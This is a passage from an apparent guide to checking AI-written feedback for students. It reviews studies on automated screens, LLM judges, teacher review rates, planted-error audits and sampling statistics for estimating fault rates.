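
### Choosing a fair human baseline

Teachers are inconsistent too. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, August 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants on an introductory programming course in the US. Students had explained in plain English what a piece of code does. The model wrote feedback on 90 of these answers and each assistant on 30, so every answer received one message from the model and three from assistants. The prompt contained the task, example correct answers and the student's answer, but no learner profile.

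Three researchers scored each message from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written it. They considered whether it acknowledged what was right, identified a flaw, gave useful guidance, kept the solution hidden and sounded conversational. They gave 79% of the model's messages a score of 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

This result measures how much the quality of the feedback text varied across different answers. The model wrote only one message per answer, so nobody knows whether a second message would have identified the same flaw. The data are from late 2024, and newer models have since replaced o1.

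The 62% figure combines the scores of nine people, whose averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. The best assistant averaged 9.63 over 30 messages, so at most three of those messages scored below 8. At least 90% therefore reached the upper band, compared with 79% of the model's. That assistant also helped to teach the course. The assistant with the lowest average typically wrote "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution. The wide spread in the assistants' scores therefore comes partly from differences between people rather than from inconsistency in each person's feedback.

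Chen and colleagues argue that the average assistant is a fairer baseline than the best one, because average feedback is closer to what most students receive. That makes sense for a large course with many assistants, but it would be too low a standard for a course where one experienced teacher comments on everything, or where assistants get proper training. The nine assistants had only written instructions, and the researchers think training might bring all of them close to the level of the best.

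A model's consistency with itself has to be compared with a person's consistency when commenting on the same answer twice. The three human raters in Frohn's study had a kappa of 0.66 to 0.91, depending on the criterion, which is mostly lower than the models' agreement with themselves. But that kappa measures agreement between different people. Differences between people also matter because, in a course with several assistants, a student's feedback depends on who writes it.

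A school can measure how consistent teachers are with each other and with themselves by asking two teachers to write feedback on 20 of the test answers, and to do it again a few weeks later without looking at their first comments. Whoever codes the model's messages then codes the teachers' comments in the same way. The school should compare the two teachers' agreement with the agreement between two runs of the model, because a larger number of runs is less likely to be unanimous. If each run has a 95% chance of the right verdict, two runs agree on about 90% of answers, but five runs all agree on only 77%.

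## Screening feedback automatically before it is sent

A model that gives the right verdict in 95% of runs will still give some students a wrong one. To catch these errors, a school can add an automated screen, a second program that checks each feedback message before the student sees it. The screen can release the message, hold it for a teacher or have the model generate a new version.

### Four kinds of screen

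| Screen | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A program searches the message for patterns | The answer "x = 1", a quotation that isn't in the student's work, too many words | A false explanation |
| Solver | Other software recomputes the answer and each line | A wrong verdict, wrong arithmetic, an objection to a correct line | A wrong reason for the right verdict |
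| Classifier | A model learns from messages that people have labelled | A message that names no mistake or suggests no next step | Faults that are rare in the labelled messages |
| Second language model | It reads the message alongside a marking scheme | Unsupported claims, undeserved praise, false explanations | Mistakes that it would make itself |

The model that writes the feedback should output its verdict and the number of the faulty line separately from the message, so that a solver has something definite to compare. In programming, the equivalent check is to run the code. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), 92.5% of the AI's written hints were helpful, but only 66% of its test cases were valid. Running a correct program on each test case would expose many of the invalid ones.

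More than 50 teams built programs to label mathematics tutoring messages for a competition described in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025). The best program agreed with the human label for whether the tutor had identified the student's mistake in 88% of cases, but a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed in 74%. The figures were 77% and 58% for whether the tutor had shown where the mistake was. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), adding training labels from a larger model improved a small model's scores on such labels by up to 22.6 percentage points, though the small model may also learn the larger one's mistakes. Classifiers can also learn other labels, such as whether a teacher would edit the message.

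A second language model can look for subtler faults. In *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback* (2024), GPT-4o commented on 240 science answers by middle school students. A second call to GPT-4o checked each comment for two faults and rewrote it if necessary. Comments with too much praise fell from 37 to 3, and comments that inferred something the answer didn't show fell from 68 to 17. One student who typed random letters was originally told "You're on the right path". The raters coded only these two faults, so the result doesn't show whether the rewriting introduced others.

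### What a screen does to 1,000 messages

Suppose 70 of 1,000 messages are faulty, the rate Herklotz and colleagues found in Munich. A screen catches 80% of the faulty messages and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Sound | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

The share of faulty messages among those sent falls from 7% to 14/851, or 1.6%. But only 56 of the 149 flags (38%) are right. With the same screen and a better writing model, that share drops sharply:

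| Faulty messages in 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Faulty messages sent | Share of sent messages that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 149 | 38% | 14 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 114 | 14% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a teacher would have to read 107 flagged messages to find 8 faulty ones. A looser threshold would reduce this work but let more faults through. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) gives a reason to keep the screen strict if people will check its flags. Teaching assistants easily corrected the AI when it wrongly marked something as missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly accepted something.

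If the model rewrites flagged messages automatically, the program should limit the number of attempts. Suppose the model always gets a certain task wrong and the screen independently has a 20% chance of missing each faulty version. The chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. It would be safer to hold the message for a teacher after it fails the screen a second time.

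### How "Dean of LLM Tutors" performed

Real screens may be much weaker than the one in this example. The most detailed test of one for educational feedback is *Dean of LLM Tutors*, now titled *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Its marking scheme has 16 criteria:

- Six score the content from 0 to 2: alignment with goals, specificity, motivating tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
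- Seven record whether the feedback covers the goal, current performance and next steps, and which of Hattie and Timperley's four levels it addresses.
- Three record whether it conflicts with the student's work or the assignment, with itself, or with known facts.

The researchers used language models to generate 1,000 artificial submissions for 155 assignments, imitating real computer science coursework. Eight OpenAI and Google models commented on a sample of 200 submissions, and three researchers labelled the comments. Four OpenAI models then applied the same criteria, with and without examples in the prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 comments with scores only, on 45 with scores and explanations, and on both sets.

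The table shows the four models with examples and two of the fine-tuned versions. The last two columns are reconstructed from the published accuracy, kappa and F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms). These figures fit a test of 100 comments with three conflict labels each, 62 of which recorded a conflict.

| Screen | Agreement on all criteria | Kappa for content | Conflicts caught (of 62) | Wrong conflict flags (of 238) |
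|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 0.02 | 6 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 74.9% | 0.08 | 6 | 4 |
| o3 | 73.5% | 0.00 | 18 | 5 |
| o3-pro | 74.3% | −0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores | 79.8% | 0.32 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores with explanations | 72.1% | 0.00 | 46 | 94 |

The version fine-tuned on scores agreed with the labels about as often as the human coders had agreed in a trial round (78.3%), but it caught only 40% of the conflicts. Its accuracy on the conflict labels was 81%, compared with 79% for a screen that never flagged anything. If its rates applied to whole messages, it would stop 28 of the 70 faulty messages in the calculation above and wrongly flag 74 sound ones. About 4.7% of the messages sent would still be faulty.

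The results for o3 and o3-pro may be slightly inflated, because the human coders could consult conflict labels that these models had suggested. No screen received a learner profile, so the test did not measure how well the screens detect false claims about a student's history.

In the proposed design, the screen approves a message, picks the best of several, or has the tutor generate a new one. The researchers tested only the scoring. They didn't regenerate any rejected message or send any feedback to students, so the effect of rejection is unknown. They used the version fine-tuned on scores to rate 2,000 comments from ten models. That version flagged conflicts in 19.5% of GPT-4.1 nano's comments, 1% of GPT-4.1's and 0.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Because it had missed so many conflicts in the test, the low figures are weak evidence that those comments were accurate.

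### Predicting what students will think

A screen could also use predictions of whether students will find a comment useful. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, using the students' ratings from their biology experiment. The students had rated feedback on six criteria, each on a three-point scale. Six models predicted the ratings, first without any information about the students and then with personality profiles drawn from the group.

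The rank correlation in the table measures how well a model ordered the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The error is the average distance between the model's predictions and the real ratings, in points.

| Model | Rank correlation, no profile | Rank correlation, with profile | Error, no profile | Error, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
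| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Profiles brought every model's ratings closer to the real ones, but they improved the ranking of comments for only three models and worsened it for the other three. Ranking matters more when a screen is used to choose the better of two comments. The models predicted individual students' ratings poorly, with correlations of about 0.1 for many of them. Giving the models six of the student's own ratings of other comments helped, but the best correlation was still only 0.48.

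The models also overrated long, detailed comments. GPT-5's rating differed from the students' average by at least a point in 65 cases, and was higher in all of them. In 29 of these, the comment was the version with all the reasoning needed for the answer. Some models produced justifications stating that the comment matched the teacher's explanation, although the prompt contained no such explanation.

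Models can agree more closely with tutors. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), model scores for mathematics tutoring replies correlated at 0.71 with experienced tutors' overall ratings and at 0.54 with their ratings for usefulness. But experts aren't a perfect guide to what helps a student either. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung and Gulwani, 2025) examined hints that experts rated highly but students found unhelpful.

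### Giving the screen the record and the solution

An automatic screen can't check a comment such as "You missed the second term in two earlier exercises" without the learner's record. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of missing information, though not in education. On one benchmark, three models checked claims with and without the source text. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on faulty claims and accuracy on sound ones, was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Access to the source made more difference than the choice of model, even though the models' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

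The screen should therefore receive the profile and the dated entries it is based on. It probably doesn't need the whole record, since in one of the experiments the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the models' ability to find errors.

Revising a message to fix problems flagged by an automatic screen can make it worse if the screen lacks relevant information. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it a report raised the share to 87%. In tutoring, a screen without access to the learner's record could lead the model to delete a true and useful remark about earlier work.

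To check claims about the subject, the screen needs a correct solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models are often better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. Having the model solve the task first helps only if its solution is right. *Feedback Without the Wait* (2026) describes a better approach, used for a large mathematics class, where human markers verify the solutions in advance and the AI uses them to write feedback. The screen could use the same solutions.

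A model may still ignore the solution. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), models often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers deliberately swapped the answers, so the problem should matter less when the solution is correct, but it could cause trouble in a course with unusual conventions.

### Whether a different model helps

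A screening model will probably approve a mistake in the feedback if it would have made the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models judged each other's answers, especially within the same model family.

Buying the second model from another company may not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured how far their errors coincided. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into a number of independent judges:

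effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Two models count as 1.4 judges at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.9 at 0.07. The small models were right only about 66% of the time, however, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so a small model adds independence but also many errors.

Adding more models doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were only as informative as about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and cheaper models built for making decisions. It is better to pair a language model with a solver or a fixed rule, because these work differently from a language model.

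Even a separate call to the same model can check feedback more reliably than the call that wrote it. In *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, an earlier study from the *DeanLLM* group, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models write personalised study advice for 66 students aged 12 to 15. When GPT-4 Turbo identified which study skills the advice supported, it agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.46 if it did so at the end of its own message and 0.81 if it did so in a separate call.

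GPT-4 Turbo also chose a sound message over a faulty one 70% of the time, while the two other models did no better than chance. But GPT-4 Turbo had written the sound message in 48 of the 80 pairs and none of the faulty ones. It chose its own messages in about 76% of all comparisons, so a bias towards its own style may explain part of its success. All three models favoured messages that broke the word limit, though GPT-4 Turbo did so only slightly. A fixed rule can reject such messages before a language model compares them.

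Requiring a judge to cite evidence, as in the claim-by-claim check, can also reduce false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

### Testing the screen with planted errors

Before using the screen, a school can estimate how often it misses errors and how often it flags sound messages. A teacher confirms that 100 messages are sound, then copies each one and plants one error in the copy. The errors should include all five kinds from the counting scheme, as well as claims that the learner record doesn't support. The school runs the screen on all 200 messages. If it flags 80 of the altered copies, its true catch rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%. The share of originals it flags gives an estimate of its false alarm rate.

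Planting errors in student work tests whether feedback overlooks them. In *SEFL* (2025), one model wrote assignments with deliberate errors, another commented on the assignments, and the researchers checked whether the feedback referred to an error.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-written programs for students' work, even though most were clean apart from a single fault and the students' errors were more varied. The school should therefore add real faulty messages to the test as teachers find them, and set some aside that are never used to adjust the screen.

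A teacher should also read a random sample of the messages that the screen releases, because reading only the 149 flagged messages would miss the 14 faulty ones that were sent.

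## How teachers review the feedback, and what they miss

Teachers still have to decide what to do with the messages an automated screen holds back, and to find the faulty ones it releases. Both tasks require noticing faults in fluent, mostly correct text, which the evidence suggests people often fail to do.

### Four ways to organise the review

A school can have a teacher approve every message, review only the flagged ones, or check a sample after students have received them. It can also have the teacher write the messages, with suggestions from the model. The table compares the teacher time needed for 1,000 messages, assuming that a teacher spends 30 seconds on each and that the screen flags 149 of them, as in the earlier example.

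| Arrangement | What the teacher reads | Teacher time | Delay for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | All 1,000 drafts | 8.3 hours | Every message waits for a teacher |
| Review flagged messages | 149 drafts | 1.2 hours | Only flagged messages wait |
| Check a sample afterwards | 300 messages, chosen at random | 2.5 hours | None |
| Choose among suggestions | Suggestions, when the teacher wants them | Normal writing time, plus the reading | As long as the teacher takes to reply |

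The number of messages teachers need to sample barely grows with the system, because they can learn almost as much about 100,000 messages from a random sample of 300 as they can about 1,000. But they check the sample after students have received the messages, so they can only correct faulty ones, not stop them.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a small simulation that Google and Eedi ran after their first trial to estimate the cost of having tutors approve every AI draft. Six tutors taught by chat while six others played students. A new chat began every minute until the tutor asked for help or left a student waiting for more than a minute. Chats took longer when tutors approved AI drafts (5.1 minutes) than when they wrote everything themselves (3.9 minutes), but tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3. That works out at about 41 chats an hour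 instead of 35, and £0.86 per chat instead of £1.00.

Approving every message therefore saved only about 14%. A tutor handling 41 chats an hour, with around eight turns in each, has about 11 seconds per turn. The simulation measured when tutors stopped coping, but nobody measured how well they checked the drafts at that pace. Longer texts need far more time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

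### When the tutor stays the author

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested AI suggestions in *Tutor CoPilot*, a randomised trial with 783 tutors at a US company that teaches by online chat. Their 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 and behind in mathematics. The trial gave 388 of the tutors a button that produced three possible replies to a student's mistake. These tutors could edit a suggestion, ask for a new one, pick a different teaching strategy or ignore them all.

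Students whose tutor had the button were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test on a lesson's topic. With lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. The software cost about $20 per tutor a year. It caused little delay, since tutors clicked the button only about once per session on average.

The gain on a standardised test would probably be small. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate it at 0.024 standard deviations for a full year of tutoring with the tool. They had planned to measure end-of-year scores, but students moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the researchers used the lesson tests instead. The study's research questions didn't cover how often suggestions were wrong or whether tutors noticed the errors. Less experienced tutors, who may gain the most from good suggestions, may also be the least able to reject bad ones.

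Suggestions can also help with longer texts. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a tool for large courses that gives instructors AI suggestions based on a marking guide, which they use to write their own comments on essays. Experienced teaching assistants had told the developers that, besides spotting an error, they have to link it to the marking guide, find the evidence in the essay and help the student without giving the answer away.

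### The first Eedi and Google trial

The best-documented test of having a person approve every AI message ran in five UK schools between 13 May and 30 June 2025. In it, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used the Eedi platform in their normal mathematics lessons. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to fixed hints after a wrong answer and 74 to tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM, a Google model based on Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

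Seventeen qualified teachers tutored students themselves and also supervised LearnLM. As supervisors, they had to revise each of its drafts until they would be happy to send it as their own. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the wrong answer, the misconception behind it, and the student's year group and predicted quiz score, but nothing about earlier tutoring sessions.

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. Most of the 926 edits were small, with a median change of 59 characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro first sorted the edits by apparent purpose, and researchers and tutors then checked the result.

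| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Explains the next step instead of asking why a correct answer is correct |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | Replaces a vague question about a graph with "So how many students are in the class?" |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | Changes "Okay" to "Great" |

All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised a problem with pacing. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had found the answer and wanted to move on, and some students lost interest. A reviewer who senses that a student has had enough can catch this problem, which an accuracy check would miss.

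The researchers report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One draft attributed the answer "Certain" to a student who had chosen "Impossible", and another included the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. But the tutors looked for these errors among the 926 drafts they had edited. The researchers describe no second check of the 2,691 approved drafts, so the 0.1% excludes any errors the tutors missed.

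The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7.0% of GPT-4's messages in Munich, but they read every message and counted anything that might confuse a student. In the Eedi trial, about 311 edits were for factual or contextual clarity, and counting them all as errors would give a rate of 8.6%. That overstates LearnLM's error rate, because many of the edits were probably harmless improvements, but it shows that the two published rates can't be compared.

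The students' results were good:

| Result after a wrong answer | Fixed hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one later try in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The data therefore favour LearnLM but are compatible with no difference or a small disadvantage.

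The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the comparison uses 704 tutoring sessions with at most 74 students. The analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance, but no adjustment is described for repeated sessions with the same student. However, three of the interviewed tutors said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. If they used such questions when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

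Tutors reviewed all of LearnLM's drafts before students received them, so the trial can't show how much that review contributed. Eedi's larger trial won't show this either, because tutors check every AI message there too.

### Teachers who rarely edit

Approval was just as common in ordinary courses. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 feedback drafts and what 117 teachers did with them. The teachers used Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers, in courses that included chemistry at Brazilian high schools and introductory computer science. GPT-4 wrote the early drafts and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the later ones. The prompts did not include a learner profile.

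The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Fifty-seven of the 117 teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most changed about two thirds of theirs or more. Some of those who never edited may have had few drafts to review. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but a few reviewed far more, so many must have reviewed only a handful. If every teacher had a 22% chance of editing each draft, a teacher with three drafts would have a 47% chance of editing none.

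Teachers mostly edited drafts to shorten them, cutting the average length of those they changed from 48 words to 41. The researchers also sorted the messages into types, including "corrective" feedback, which gives the verdict or the right answer with little explanation, and "high-information" feedback, which adds explanations or strategies. Among edited drafts, the high-information share fell from 60% to 48%. It is unknown whether students benefited. The shorter versions may have been easier to use, as the plain comments were in Furuhashi and colleagues' biology experiment, or they may have lost an explanation that some students needed.

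Some edits changed the judgement itself. One teacher replaced congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another kept the praise but added a warning about plagiarism, which the model had no way to detect.

Borchers and colleagues also tried to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it. Their best model had an AUC of 0.75 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.77), and the low end of that interval is barely better than guessing. They tested the model on teachers whose drafts it had not seen in training, which is a fair test but a hard one because teachers' habits differ so much. Even an accurate model would predict only which drafts teachers edit, and teachers often edit for length. A school that used it to screen messages might flag long ones and release short ones that are false.

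These teachers also tagged each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect before the model wrote a draft, and the program put the tag in the prompt. The model therefore didn't have to decide whether the student was right, which is where a mistake does the most damage. This makes the 77.8% very weak evidence about systems in which the model judges the answer itself.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

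If teachers approve most drafts, the drafts may be good, or the teachers may not be reading them closely. These two invented systems have the same approval rate:

| Out of 1,000 drafts | Good drafts, careful teacher | Poor drafts, hurried teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Faulty drafts the teacher corrects | 18 | 60 |
| Sound drafts the teacher edits for style | 202 | 160 |
| Drafts the teacher approves unchanged | 780 | 780 |
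| Faulty drafts that reach students | 2 | 140 |

A 78% approval rate by teachers would fit both columns, although students in the second would receive 70 times as many faulty messages. A falling edit rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the teachers may have stopped expecting to find faults.

Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement, because teachers may accept a draft when they are short of time or editing takes too much effort. Approving a draft takes one click, while correcting it means working out what is wrong and writing something better. The only way to find out how closely teachers read the drafts is to give them some with known faults.

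### What happens when researchers plant errors

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the score was too harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then scored the work themselves, using a list beside it that showed which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair score.

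The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' scores were from the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Fair score | Score shown | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The average corrections differed by 0.20 points. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction teachers made when the score had a human label. A third of the reported effect therefore comes from the adjustment. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

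The size of the remaining error matters more than the AI label. In all four conditions, an average of between 46% and 64% of the original error remained, even with the right answers marked on the page. These averages don't show how many teachers noticed the mistake. Half may have corrected it fully and half ignored it, or most may have corrected it partly.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed more inclined to accept the AI's harsh score. These differences are uncertain, but nothing here supports choosing reviewers because they are good with computers.

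The teachers in that experiment judged a number rather than written feedback. The closest test with written drafts comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of them. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft. Only one physician addressed all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

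The 33% is a rough figure because it is based on 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, and teachers checking a familiar equation might do better. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a misheard word often looks out of place, while a false explanation from a language model can read as smoothly as a true one.

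The same review warns that omissions may be especially difficult to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Feedback can likewise leave out a student's mistake. If a message praises the student's last three lines but never mentions the mistake with the brackets, it contains no false sentence for a reviewer to notice.

Suppose a teacher catches faults at the physicians' rate, and 70 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. If the teacher reads all 1,000, which takes 8.3 hours, about 47 faulty messages still reach students. If the teacher reads only the 149 flagged drafts, which include 56 of the faulty ones, the reading takes 1.2 hours and about 51 faulty messages get through. The seven extra hours would stop only about four more. A teacher who caught 90% of the faults in the flagged drafts would let only about 20 faulty messages through, so reading the flagged drafts more carefully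 would help more than reading every draft.

### What one message can't reveal

Teachers who review messages one at a time would miss some faults, however carefully they read. In the invented swap test, the model revealed the corrected line far more often when the profile included "English language learner". A careful teacher could still have approved each of those replies, because the difference is visible only across many messages.

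Something similar could happen with the prompt from the Eedi trial. If the platform predicted a quiz score below 50%, the prompt included the instruction "Use brief, simple language". At 80% or above, it instructed LearnLM to help with more advanced concepts. This may well be good teaching, but a tutor looking at one short, simple message can't tell whether the model's messages to weaker students also require less thinking.

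Reviewers can also be biased, and their biases are just as hard to see in a single decision. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered experiment, each teacher marks one handwritten script under a randomly chosen student name. Some teachers work alone and others have an AI assistant, which gives some of them systematically fair or systematically harsh guidance. Because each teacher marks only one script, the researchers can detect bias only by comparing teachers.

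Teachers can't see drift for the same reason. A message in session 3 that sends the student back to practising brackets may look sensible to a teacher who doesn't know that the student solved four equations with brackets in session 2. This is worse on a platform with a pool of tutors, because a different person may approve the messages each week.

Somebody therefore has to review the messages in other groupings too. Once a month, a teacher can choose several students and read all the messages sent to each one in order, next to that student's learner record. The teacher can also compare messages sent to different students who made the same mistake.

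### A procedure for reviewers

Reviewers should judge the student's work before they see the draft. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back the AI's decision until the end, so that it doesn't become the starting point for the human's. The review screen could therefore work in this order:

1. It shows the task, the verified solution and the student's work.
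2. The reviewer records a verdict and the most important error, for example "wrong, brackets in line 1".
3. It shows the draft, with the source of each claim beside it.
4. It shows any warning from the automated screen.

Writing down the student's mistake before reading the draft feedback takes longer than reading the draft straight away. In a live chat, there may be time for it only at the first message, when the tutor has to understand the mistake anyway. A reviewer who has written "brackets in line 1" will immediately see that "Nearly. Look again at your last division." points the student to the wrong step.

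The reviewer then answers five questions:

- Does the verdict match mine?
- Does the message deal with the error I noted?
- Do the sources support everything it says about this student?
- Does it leave the decisive step to the student?
- Is it short and clear enough for this student to use now?

A "no" to any of the first three questions usually means a fault, while the last two are more often matters of judgement. The reviewer should record each edit as a correction or a change of style, because the total edit rate counts both together.

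**Planted errors** measure how many faults reviewers catch. The program can put a faulty draft in the queue about once in every 50 messages. It must never send one of these drafts to a student, so if the reviewer approves one, the program blocks it, sends a sound version that a teacher has already checked, and shows the reviewer what was wrong. The planted errors can be the same kinds used to test the automated screen, including both harsh and lenient verdicts.

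Reviewers should know that the queue contains drafts with planted errors. This may make them read more carefully, which is welcome, but it also means the results may not apply to review without planted errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the school needs to pool results across people and months and shouldn't use 20 drafts to rank its teachers.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many faults reached students. If reviewers catch 70% of planted faults and have corrected 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real faults, of which about six reached students. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, in which case more than six did.

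**Double review** gives another estimate of how many faulty drafts teachers miss. A second teacher reads a random sample of the same drafts without seeing the first teacher's decisions. Suppose the first finds 12 faulty drafts and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. If they find faults independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. But two teachers are likely to overlook the same well-hidden faults, which makes this estimate too low as well. Their disagreements also show where the school hasn't yet decided what counts as a fault.

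### How many messages to check

To estimate how many faulty messages students receive, a teacher has to read a random sample of the messages as sent, including the approved ones. If a share p of all messages is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n random messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If the teacher finds no faults in 300 messages, the school can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For other large samples with no faults, dividing 3 by the number of messages gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence.

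| Faults found in 300 messages | The rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The rule assumes that the reader finds every fault in the sample. A reader who catches only a third of them, like the physicians, could report a clean sample of 300 when the true rate was as high as 3%. Teachers should therefore read the sample more slowly than they read messages for everyday approval. At two minutes per message, the sample takes ten hours, which the school can divide among several teachers.

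A sample in which teachers find no errors is also evidence only about the group of messages it was drawn from. If the school wants the same assurance about language learners, it needs to check 300 of their messages. If a sample of 300 covers ten topics, it may include only 30 messages on each, and teachers could easily miss a problem that affects one topic.

A school with enough staff should begin by approving every message from a new system. Once reviewers have carefully read 300 messages without finding a fault, and they catch most planted errors, the school can move to reviewing only flagged messages and a sample each term. The 300 messages should be the model's drafts before any teacher edits them, because students will receive most drafts unedited after the move. If the model or prompt changes, the school should go back to approving every message until a new sample has no faults.

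## Telling students, correcting mistakes and meeting legal duties

Some faulty feedback will reach students no matter how carefully teachers review it. The harm depends largely on whether students notice the error, and they usually don't when the AI tutor marks a wrong answer as correct.

### What wrong feedback does to learning

The most detailed evidence predates language models. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 65 students in an introductory programming course. The students explained in plain English what a piece of code does, and a simple text classifier marked each explanation right or wrong. Students always saw example answers below the mark. To produce enough errors, the researchers marked two questions right and two wrong for everyone, whatever they had written.

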